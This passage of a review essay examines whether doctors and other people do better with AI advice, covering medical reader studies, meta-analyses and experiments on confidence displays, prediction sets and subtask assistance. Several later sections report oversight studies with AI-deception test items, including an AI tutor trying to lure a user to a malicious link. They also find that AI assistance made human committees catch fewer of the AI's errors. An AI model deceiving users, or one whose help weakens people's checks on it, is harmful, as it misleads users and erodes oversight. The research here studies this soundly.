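extra false alarms = 48 × (1 − s)

The two are equal when s is about 23%. Below that, each extra stroke found comes with more than one extra false alarm.

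The first formula overstates the gain in sensitivity for an ordinary hospital, because most of the strokes in the test were challenging. If a quarter of strokes are challenging and readers find all the others unaided, sensitivity rises by about 5 points instead of 16. The table shows both versions.

| Strokes per 1,000 scans | Extra strokes found, test mix | Extra strokes found, ordinary mix | Extra false alarms |
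|---|---|---|---|
| **680** | 109 | 37 | 15 |
| **100** | 16 | 5 | 43 |
| **20** | 3 | 1 | 47 |

The last row may be the most realistic for an emergency department that scans many people with dizziness or headache. In that row, the AI would lead to more than 40 extra false alarms for each extra stroke found. That could still be worthwhile if a second look or a follow-up scan quickly corrects a false alarm, but it is harder to justify if each one leads to a hospital stay and drugs that increase the risk of bleeding.

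Radiologists at the same hospital would gain less than the readers in the experiment. Their original reports, written with access to the patients' records, had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.6%. The reports missed 54 strokes, and the AI marked 43 of these. If radiologists had accepted all 43 marks, they would have found about 12 more of every 1,000 strokes. They would also have had to dismiss false marks on about half of the scans without a stroke. Jeong and colleagues did not measure how long that takes, and they warn of alarm fatigue. One of them works for the company that makes the program.

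### Experience and difficulty

In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that less experienced clinicians gained most from AI assistance. They had 18 readers look for collapsed lungs on 125 X-rays, first without the AI and then with it. The AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.837 for junior radiographers, who take the X-rays, and from 0.908 to 0.933 for qualified radiologists. Because everyone read the X-rays without the AI first, practice may account for some of the gain. The AI alone reached 0.965, higher than any group using it.

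Ho and colleagues' study is one of the few to compare the AI's benefit on supposedly hard and easy images. They included many X-rays with skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. But skin folds did not significantly reduce accuracy, and the AI's benefit did not differ significantly between X-rays with and without them. Small collapses would have made a better test because they were clearly harder to identify than large ones, but the researchers did not include an interaction between collapse size and AI assistance in their analysis.

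Junior readers also gained most from AI assistance in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*. Six radiologists diagnosed patients from written descriptions of 500 brain scans, with and without the language model DeepSeek-R1. Their average accuracy was 74.6% without the model and 90.6% with it. The model's help changed the diagnosis in 128 cases, improving it in 104 and worsening it in 24. In one case, a junior radiologist mistook a brain abscess for a tumour, then corrected the error after reading the model's reasoning. Abscesses accounted for only 39 of the 9,973 diagnoses in the study's main dataset.

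Wang and colleagues also tested the model alone on straightforward and challenging cases. Asking for up to three diagnoses instead of one helped more on the challenging cases. Three diagnoses are bound to include the right answer more often than one, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

The kidney cancer and stroke studies didn't show the usual relationship between seniority and benefit from AI. In the kidney cancer study, the urological pathologists' median accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.7% with AI, while the pathologists with other specialties stayed at 76.7%. The residents' median rose from 56.7% to 63.3%, which could be chance. In the stroke study, the neuroradiologist had the lowest unaided sensitivity of the five readers, 62.9%, and reached 94.7% with AI. With only seven specialists in the first study and one in the second, these results don't establish a rule,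 but they fit Yu and colleagues' finding that experience poorly predicts who benefits.

Experience may give radiologists some protection against bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Without unaided readings of the same mammograms, we can't tell how much of each gap is harm from wrong suggestions and how much is help from right ones.

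The residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) assessed simulated breast-imaging cases with correct or deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. They chose the right next step for the patient 84.0% of the time with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Wrong estimates clearly reduced the accuracy of residents early in their training but hardly affected advanced residents. But in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI advice often misled even very experienced radiologists, so a few more years of training may not be enough to protect against it.

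AI can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms. When they changed a rating, their reasons were fairly evenly split and included the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mostly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Readers in the stroke study also became more confident on challenging cases. Extra confidence is useful if the doctor has looked again and found the lesion, but if the doctor and the AI are both wrong, it may discourage the doctor from asking a colleague.

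### How a reader study can exaggerate the benefit

Researchers sometimes classify cases as difficult because readers got them wrong, which can make a useless AI appear to help. Suppose a radiologist has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 equally hard cases, and therefore gets about 30 wrong. If the researchers call those 30 difficult and show them again with a useless AI, the radiologist will get about 21 right. Accuracy on the "difficult" cases will appear to have risen from 0% to 70%. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more typical one.

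Researchers can avoid the problem by defining difficulty in advance or basing it on the errors of people outside the experiment. A comparison group that reads the cases twice without help would reveal the problem, but the rheumatology study didn't have one.

The same effect appears when researchers ask which readers gain most. In the kidney cancer study, pathologists with lower unaided accuracy gained more from the AI, with a correlation of −0.66, which the researchers call an "expert paradox". Gain is assisted accuracy minus unaided accuracy, so bad luck in the unaided session both lowers a reader's starting score and increases their gain. If assisted and unaided scores were uncorrelated and varied equally between readers, the correlation between unaided accuracy and gain would be −0.71. The observed figure is close to that, so it gives little reason to think that the AI helped weaker pathologists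 more.

The stroke study defined difficulty in advance, but its choice of scans raises another doubt. Jeong and colleagues say they selected the challenging strokes at random. The hospital's reports had missed 38 of the 932 challenging strokes, so a random sample of 130 should include about five of the missed ones. However, the study lists the reports' sensitivity on its scans as only 80.1%, which implies more than 30 missed strokes. Unless that figure is a mistake, the test contained far more previously missed strokes than chance would produce. The gain of about 21 points on challenging strokes might then overstate the benefit for small strokes in general, and the ordinary-mix figures in the table above might also be too high.

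Test sets with a high share of disease are often unavoidable, because a random sample of 30 kidney cancers would usually contain no FH-deficient cancer. But precision measured on such a set does not apply to ordinary work, where the disease is much rarer. A pathologist with the median sensitivity and precision in the assisted session would find 10 of the 15 cancers and wrongly flag about three of the other 15 slides. Among 10,000 kidney cancers, of which 40 were FH-deficient, the same error rates would produce 27 correct flags and about 1,900 false ones. Precision would fall from 77.8% to about 1.4%. The true figure might be higher, because the other slides in the study were chosen to resemble FH-deficient cancer, and most kidney cancers are easier to distinguish from it.

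Having few cases is as limiting as having few readers. The Asan study seems to have used all 15 slides of the cancer that were left after training and tuning. Adding more pathologists would show more precisely how people judge those 15 slides, but not how they would judge slides from other patients.

Finally, researchers tend to test an AI on the task it was built for. Ho and colleagues chose a program that had reached an AUC of 0.999 for collapsed lungs in an earlier study, and the Asan team trained its AI to recognise the one cancer that the pathologists were asked about. Such experiments show how people use a good system on the kind of case it was designed for, but a hospital's AI will also be used on diseases that are rare in its training data. The Asan slides included two examples of collecting duct carcinoma, another rare kidney cancer. The AI had been trained on only three slides of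 it, and it wrongly labelled both examples as FH-deficient cancer.

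## Experiments on helping people follow advice only when it is right

The pathologists who gained most from the kidney cancer AI were also misled by it most often. Raising or lowering people's trust in advice therefore helps in some cases and hurts in others. Getting people to follow advice only when it is right is harder, and researchers have tried several ways to encourage this, with limited success so far.

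### Measuring conditional reliance

Conditional reliance has two measures, the share of correct advice that a person accepts and the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The overall rate of agreement with the system does not reveal either share. In the invented example below, two doctors each receive advice on 100 yes-or-no questions. The advice is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20.

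| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice accepted** | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| **Wrong advice rejected** | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| **Agreement with the system** | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| **Correct decisions** | 74 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

Both doctors agree with the system 90% of the time. Doctor A rejects 10% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice, and would do better by always following the system, which gets 80 cases right. Doctor B rejects wrong advice far more often than correct advice, and gets more cases right than the system does.

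If a is the share of advice that is right, u the share of correct advice accepted and v the share of wrong advice rejected, then on yes-or-no questions

accuracy = a × u + (1 − a) × v

The person does better than the system alone when

(1 − a) × v > a × (1 − u)

To be more accurate than the system alone, a person has to reject wrong advice in more cases than they reject correct advice. This is difficult when the system is accurate. If 95% of the advice is right, someone who rejects 2% of the correct advice must reject 38% of the wrong advice just to match the system. On a rare kind of case where only 40% of the advice is right, the same person needs to reject just over 1% of the wrong advice. Reliance figures that combine all cases can't show how people respond to advice on the rare ones.

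When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. For such questions, researchers report people's accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

Researchers can record a person's first answer before showing the advice, so they can tell whether the advice changed the answer or the person already agreed with it. They then count how often people correct a wrong answer after good advice and how often they keep a right answer after bad advice.

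### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all. To put different measures on one scale, the paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

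On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because the better party in each experiment is whichever scored higher, and luck tends to inflate the higher of two scores.

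The result depended on the task. Measured against the better party, g was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options, as in most diagnosis, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 could be due to chance.

The effect of combining people and AI depended even more on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw each case with the AI's prediction, and some also read how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

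| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. A simpler explanation may also apply. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. A person who is better than the AI can start from their own judgement, and any useful correction from the AI makes the result better than either would achieve alone. A person who is worse than the AI has to give up many of their own answers just to match it.

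This is mildly encouraging for experts who face rare cases that the system handles badly, since they would be better than the system at those cases. But the averages compare whole experiments, not kinds of case within an experiment. An expert who is weaker than the system on most cases may have learned to defer to it by the time a rare case arrives.

Some popular design features, including explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, made no significant difference. The evidence is not strong enough to support Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers give these features less attention. Experiments with and without a confidence display also differed in many other ways, and most of the variation between results was unexplained.

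The same researchers have since automated the analysis and restricted it to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

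This time, improvements over people working alone were larger in studies that included explanations. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, a design that only three of the earlier experiments had used. These are associations across studies, so they don't show that either feature caused the improvement. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

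### Showing confidence

On a yes-or-no question, the best policy is to follow advice whenever the system is more likely to be right than you are. A confidence display makes this possible only if the number is accurate for that kind of case. Suppose a system displays 90% confidence when diagnosing a rare disease but is right 60% of the time. A doctor who would be right 70% of the time alone drops to 60% by relying on the display and following the system's advice.

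The meta-analysis found no reliable benefit from such displays, and in the skin lesion study described earlier, false probabilities misled even the experts.

Sometimes an AI's confidence score isn't worth displaying. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* calculated an AI's confidence in 39 ways on conversations in which another AI might be deceiving someone. None separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.5. Recalibration can't fix this, because answers that had the same score before would still have the same score afterward.

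### Showing a set of possible answers

A prediction set is a list of answers, which conformal prediction can make long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. It can also do more than inform. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe a system by Straitouri and colleagues in which the person must choose an answer from the set. The person then doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI. With a forced choice,

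accuracy = share of sets that include the right answer × accuracy on those sets

If people must choose from the system's set of answers and 95% of sets include the right one, a person who is right 70% of the time alone benefits only if they are right more than about 74% of the time when the set includes the answer. If the sets for a rare disease include it only half the time, even a specialist who would recognise the disease at once can be right on at most half of those cases. Letting people choose an answer outside the set removes that limit, but they must then decide again when to trust the system.

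Paat and Shen simulated this arrangement with several people. For each image, their method selects people whose answers are likely to be reliable given the set and combines their choices. It classified everyday photographs more accurately than simpler methods, such as picking people at random.

The people's original answers were real, but nobody saw a prediction set. The simulation assumes that removing an option doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the others. For example, if a person would choose the right answer 50% of the time and two wrong ones 30% and 20% of the time, the simulation assumes that removing the 20% option would make them right 62.5% of the time. A real person might instead treat the set as a hint and reconsider all the options. The method also requires an estimate of how often each person confuses each pair of answers, which is hard to get for rare diseases.

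### Asking for the person's judgement first

People who commit to an answer before seeing advice may be less likely to copy it without thinking. Critiquing systems also start from the person's own solution. Researchers call designs that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing". *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that these designs limit overreliance better than confidence displays and explanations do.

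The drawback is that people can find it hard to give up their first answer. That may be why late suggestions had no significant effect in the trial with British GPs.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that asking first raises the share of wrong advice rejected from 10% to 30% but lowers the share of correct advice accepted from 95% to 90%. On 100 yes-or-no questions where 80% of the advice is right, people avoid four errors and make four new ones. If only 40% is right, they avoid twelve errors and make two new ones. If these effects were the same for both kinds of case, it would make sense to ask first only on cases that the system is likely to get wrong.

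### Withholding advice

A system can also withhold uncertain predictions, which helps if people do better without them. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when they saw the AI's uncertain predictions, so withholding those should have helped. Weaker readers may still benefit from advice that is often wrong, as the next study shows.

Another option is to show people the evidence but withhold the conclusion. Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking. According to Shi and colleagues, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Combining people's answers with the AI's was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. A medical version might display the acne prescription and published reports of the reaction without naming a diagnosis. It would still depend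 on the system finding the right evidence, and misleading evidence could persuade people as much as a wrong verdict.

### Two suggestions on an AI's least certain questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, from May 2026, tested two kinds of assistance. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested specialist knowledge or fact-finding, some required reading a long text, and some asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants.

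After excluding one source of questions that was too easy for the AI, the researchers tested on 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9%, so a perfect choice between them would have reached about 78%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone could easily be chance, and the study had only about a 5% probability of detecting an effect so small.

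The researchers then concentrated on 191 questions where the AI was least confident, of which they used 122 for the final test. New participants received one of two kinds of help:

- With two candidate answers, they saw the two that the AI considered likeliest, each with a short explanation.
- With subtasks, the AI split the question into about nine parts and answered those on which it was confident. People answered the rest, and the AI combined everything into a final answer.

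The two candidate answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% that the AI reached alone. When the researchers instead scored the majority answer to each question, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. The assisted majority got one more of the 122 questions right than the AI did.

| Individual accuracy | No assistance | Two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| **46 questions that the AI got right** | 43.5% | 60.9% |
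| **76 questions that the AI got wrong** | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. About 24 of the 36 extra correct answers were on questions that the AI got right, and the improvement on the other questions could be due to chance. People were only slightly selective, adopting a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

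Withholding the AI's uncertain suggestions would still have made these participants less accurate. The AI was wrong on most of the questions, but participants answering alone would have been wrong more often.

Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. For example, after reading a long story, people could use a suggested answer to find the relevant passage. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, people seemed to accept a suggestion to avoid the work. They also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was right.

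Subtasks gave worse results overall, with individual accuracy of 26.3%, but they helped with questions that break into separate facts. On 20 fact-finding questions, the majority answer was right on 11 with subtasks, compared with 9 without help and 6 for the AI alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, however, the number right fell from 6 to 1.

On the 17 questions about deception, it fell from 9 to zero. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The system divided this into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none of which was about whether the tutor was suspicious. Dividing a diagnosis into parts carries the same danger. If none of the subtasks covers a drug reaction, the doctor may complete them all correctly and still miss it.

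### Assistance that removes useful disagreement

The follow-up by Shi and colleagues, published in October 2026, used 3,957 questions from eight sources, all related to checking the behaviour or output of AI systems. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific and treated the most common answer among three people as a committee's decision.

Here, unaided committees and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, were almost equally accurate, answering 62.5% and 65.3% of questions correctly. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A perfect router, which always picks a correct answer if either party has one, would therefore reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. On the test questions, a perfect router would be more accurate choosing between people and either of two AI models than choosing between the two models. People's errors overlapped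 less with an AI's than the two AIs' errors did with each other.

The researchers adapted both kinds of assistance. Sonnet now gave three candidate answers in random order, without indicating which it preferred. Google's Gemini divided questions into subtasks, explained why each one mattered, and left blank the ones it was unsure about. The table shows how committee accuracy changed. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the same model's answer when it worked alone.

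| | All questions | AI alone right | AI alone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three candidate answers (Sonnet)** | 62.5% to 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% to 20.6% |
| **Subtasks (Gemini)** | 62.5% to 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% to 21.8% |

Average accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With three candidate answers, the share of questions that committees got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. This lowered the maximum accuracy achievable by perfect routing between committees and Sonnet from 78.0% to about 72%. On a set of questions about whether a plan of action was safe, accuracy rose for safe plans but fell for detailed unsafe plans, from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

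Showing people a list of alternatives didn't protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right one in a lie-detection task, and 16% in a task about people's preferences. Choosing at random from three would have given 33%. People couldn't see the ranking, so probably either they found the same wrong answer convincing themselves or Sonnet's explanation persuaded them.

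On questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. People mostly reviewed the AI's work, although the design was meant to make them contribute their own.

The tested routers recovered little of the potential gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question source, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pair. Even when they used the routing rule that did best on the test data for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI. Some combinations gained, but not consistently. Confidence was moderately informative, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, but a router also needs an estimate of whether the people are right. People who worked with subtasks reported higher confidence, so a router that compared confidence chose their answers more often.

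These comparisons don't prove that assistance caused people to repeat the AI's errors. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that they assigned participants at random. The assistants also had no internet search, whereas the AI working alone could search the internet for questions from two of the eight sources, which supplied over a third of the questions. Accuracy with candidate answers fell by 26.3 points on one of these sources, a set of fact-finding questions, and worse advice may explain part of that drop. But the May study also found that people gained mainly when the AI was right, so these flaws probably don't explain the whole pattern.

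Shi and colleagues caught two mistakes in their own data, either of which could have reversed a conclusion about whether the assistance worked. Early unaided questions had about seven answers each, compared with three for assisted ones. Because larger committees are more accurate, this made assistance look harmful. On another source, their software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of formatting but almost none of the answers given with subtasks, which made subtasks look better than they were.

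### How far the results apply to experts

The participants in both 2026 studies were experienced online workers who were not selected for knowledge of the subject. Ordinary people also labelled the photographs in Paat and Shen's simulation. The 2024 meta-analysis covered doctors, students and online workers and found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 update, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

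The effects may therefore differ greatly in size for doctors. An expert could have brought knowledge to the May study's science questions that other participants lacked. An expert who is stronger than the AI on the cases where it is least certain might do better without advice on those cases, whereas the May participants did better with it. Experts might also find it easier to reject wrong suggestions, though the mammogram and skin lesion experiments show that they often fail to do so.

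The conditions also differed from those of clinical work. In the May study, people without assistance could search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. They spent about three minutes on each question and had no patient to examine.

Neither study specifically tested rare cases. The May researchers selected questions the AI was unsure about, which are one kind of hard case for it. This selection would have excluded cases in which the AI confidently mistakes a rare disease for a common one.

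### Size, stability and cost

All these studies test whether people and AI achieve complementarity, meaning that the team is more accurate than either member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that this is too narrow a goal. The usual measure is pass or fail, whatever the size of the gain. If the better member is 90.0% accurate alone, the team passes whether it is 90.1% or 99% accurate. A team that is right 40% of the time also passes if its members are right 30% and 35% of the time alone. The measure can hide failures on a small group of patients. It also can't be calculated until the right answers are known, so it can't help a doctor decide what to do about the patient in the room.

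The paper treats past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable. This evidence is strong if the gain is large enough to matter, lasts when the system or the patients change, and doesn't require too much extra work. Other evidence includes testing in the intended setting, training for users, and monitoring after the system is introduced. A team can also be reliable without complementarity, because nobody can improve on a system that is always right.

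The May study shows why these criteria are useful. Assisted people beat the AI on the questions it was least certain about, but by less than one percentage point, or by one question when the majority decided. The gain wasn't stable either, since showing three candidate answers slightly lowered overall accuracy in the October study. Each question also took several minutes of human work. Shi and colleagues found that assistance sometimes made people much slower without making them more accurate.

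A small average gain can still be important for rare cases, so researchers should measure the gain on the kind of case the design is meant to help.

The time needed to find each extra case also depends on which patients get the extra step. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and spending two more minutes on each patient would let doctors find every case instead of half. They would spend about 67 hours per extra case if they did this for everyone, but just over three hours if a flag limited the step to 5% of patients without missing any who have the disease.

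## Observation of decision support in use

In experiments, researchers choose which cases get extra help. At work, experts usually decide for themselves whether to open a support tool, and that depends on noticing that the case is difficult.

### Whether experts look for help on the right cases

Hutchinson, Brereton and colleagues (2021), in *The Use and Effectiveness of an Online Diagnostic Support System*, studied laboratory staff who examine blood films, which are thin smears of blood on a slide. More than 3,000 people belong to a British training scheme that sends them digital images of blood films to diagnose. The researchers built a website with pictures of each type of cell, the diseases in which it appears and the common mistakes in recognising it. Participants didn't have to use the website and could consult anything else.

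People used the website more when a case was hard. Across five cases, visits to the relevant pages closely followed the share of people who had got the case wrong years earlier, before the website existed. Differences in difficulty accounted for 85% of the variation in visits (R² = 0.85), but with only five cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 99%.

The researchers interpret this as people using the website selectively, depending on how difficult they thought the case was. But the researchers measured difficulty by other people's past errors, and the website recorded visits only by date and country, so nobody knows which participants looked. They also counted only visits to pages about the correct diagnosis. Some visitors may have been confirming a diagnosis they already suspected, while people considering the wrong diagnosis would have looked at other pages or not looked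 at all.

To test whether the website improved accuracy, the researchers released the same five images again an average of 5.4 years later, with new case descriptions and links to the website. Average accuracy rose from 44% to 55%, and it improved most on the harder cases. One of these was adult T-cell leukaemia-lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, which 108 of 829 people (13%) named in the first release and 513 of 1,282 (40%) named in the second.

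Some of the gain may have come from other changes over those years. Participants in the second release probably had better screens, faster connections and more practice with online references. If the researchers had also released a few old images without links to the website, they could have measured how much accuracy had improved anyway. They were also evaluating a tool they had built.

One of the five cases suggests how an expert can fail to notice that a case is hard. The patient had glandular fever, a common viral infection, and Southeast Asian ovalocytosis, an inherited disorder that changes the shape of red blood cells. In the first release, 97% of participants recognised the viral infection, but only 7% identified the red-cell disorder and three-quarters gave no red-cell diagnosis. Someone who has already found a correct explanation has little reason to look for help. With the website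 available, 26% identified the disorder, but 40% still gave no red-cell diagnosis. The participants knew that the scheme had chosen the film for training. In a laboratory, where most films are routine, even more people might stop looking once they recognise the infection.

*Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) studied the same problem with real patients. Junior doctors in four English children's units could use ISABEL, a program that suggests diagnoses they may have overlooked, whenever they felt unsure. Over five months they tried to use it in 595 of 6,903 assessments (8.6%). Many of these attempts failed because connections were slow and there were too few computers, and the researchers could obtain medical records for only 104 patients.

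A panel of senior doctors judged the initial list of diagnoses unsafe, meaning that it left out something important, for 47 of the 104 patients (45%). After the doctors who made the lists saw ISABEL's suggestions, the number fell to 34 (33%). In five of those 34 cases, ISABEL had suggested what was missing and the doctor ignored it. Several of the researchers had ties to the charity that ran the program.

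Nobody reviewed the 6,308 assessments in which the doctors did not look for help. If 45% of the 595 assessments in which they did look for help were unsafe, that is about 270 unsafe assessments. The other 6,308 would include just as many if only 4.3% of them were unsafe. The doctors could therefore have been very good at sensing difficulty and still not have looked for help in half of the unsafe assessments.

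The doctors were also poor judges of how much the program had helped, as their ratings of its usefulness had a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual improvement in their diagnoses. Ramnarayan and colleagues therefore suggest that using the program for every patient might be better. Doctors typically spent about a minute and a half on the suggestions, so this would have added roughly 170 hours over the five months, plus the time to enter each child's symptoms. A program that works from the patient's record, like the one Kostopoulou and colleagues built for British GPs, would save most of the typing, but it would still present unusual diagnoses for thousands of children with ordinary infections.

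### Reanalysing cases that specialists could not solve

A hospital usually knows which patients it has been unable to diagnose. If it uses a support tool only for them, it doesn't have to rely on doctors to recognize difficult cases during a busy shift. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI did this with 376 unsolved cases and published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. According to OpenAI, physicians reached a diagnosis in 18 of the cases (4.8%).

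The researchers used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that, like DeepRare, searches the medical literature. According to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial ayudó a diagnosticar a 18 niños con enfermedades raras* (2026), they gave it each patient's clinical notes, symptoms and a shortlist of suspect genes. They asked it for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it. LabMedica reports that specialists then assessed each proposal against standard criteria for genetic variants and ordered more tests only if it met the criteria.

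A certified laboratory confirmed each diagnosis before anyone told the family, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). One patient, now 28, learned after nearly two decades that she has myofibrillar myopathy, an incurable disease that gradually weakens the muscles.

It is unclear how many false leads the specialists had to check and how long they spent on them. If the model proposed an explanation for every patient, 358 proposals led to no confirmed diagnosis, or about 20 for each one that did. ABC News reports six to ten minutes per case, which could be the model's running time or the time a specialist needed to review its output. If it was the specialist's time, the reviews took between 2 and 3.5 hours per diagnosis, not counting any laboratory tests. If each review took an hour, they would have taken about 21 hours per diagnosis,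 which might still be acceptable for families who have waited years for an answer.

Pplware's *OpenAI ajudou a diagnosticar 18 doenças raras em crianças* reports that seven of the 18 diagnoses were "rediscoveries", in which another hospital had already identified the disease but had not shared the result widely. The other 11 diagnoses, 2.9% of the cases, were new. The rediscoveries are still a useful check on the model if it had no access to the earlier results.

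The yield also doesn't show how much the model added beyond an ordinary review. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, told ABC News that a negative genetic test may not stay negative, because researchers keep linking more genes to diseases. Specialists reviewing the same cases with current literature would probably have solved some of them without the model.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. It supplied the model and took part in the research, and the hospital is one of its customers. Three weeks before the study came out, OpenAI published *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses*, a promotional article that claims more than 40 diagnoses of rare conditions and links to the company's sales team. Independent laboratory tests make the 18 diagnoses more credible, but they can't correct for a selective account of the costs.

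Reanalysis also can't help patients whose doctors believe a wrong diagnosis, because these cases aren't on the unsolved list. The blood-film scheme had the same gap, since people stopped looking once they had found the virus.

### German screening with labels and warnings

The system can also select which cases need attention. Leibig and colleagues' referral simulations assumed that radiologists would accept the system's decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports what happened when German radiologists used a later version of that system in their daily work. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

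Radiologists read every examination, including the just over half that the software labels "normal". They see this label before they open the images. For the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total, the software uses the delayed warning that Leibig and colleagues proposed. The warning marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. The software gives no advice on the remaining examinations.

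In the AI group, which had 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups.

The main source of bias is that radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which contained most of the cancers. The researchers learned of this while collecting the data and had to change their analysis. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so about half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable because the group without AI had more suspicious mammograms.

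The warnings are more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 warnings. According to the paper, these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. In each of the 204 cases, the system had rated the mammogram highly suspicious although at least one radiologist had judged it normal.

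The "normal" label might have the opposite effect and make some cancers easier to miss. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that label, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the other group, radiologists worked without the software and found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 16 more.

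Chance or differences between the groups could explain this gap. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with a "normal" label (1.2% versus 1.1%), so they weren't simply approving whatever the software had cleared. But they typically spent 16 seconds on an examination with that label and 30 seconds on one without advice. A loss of 16 detections would be small beside the 204 that followed from warnings, so it could easily go unnoticed in an overall detection rate.

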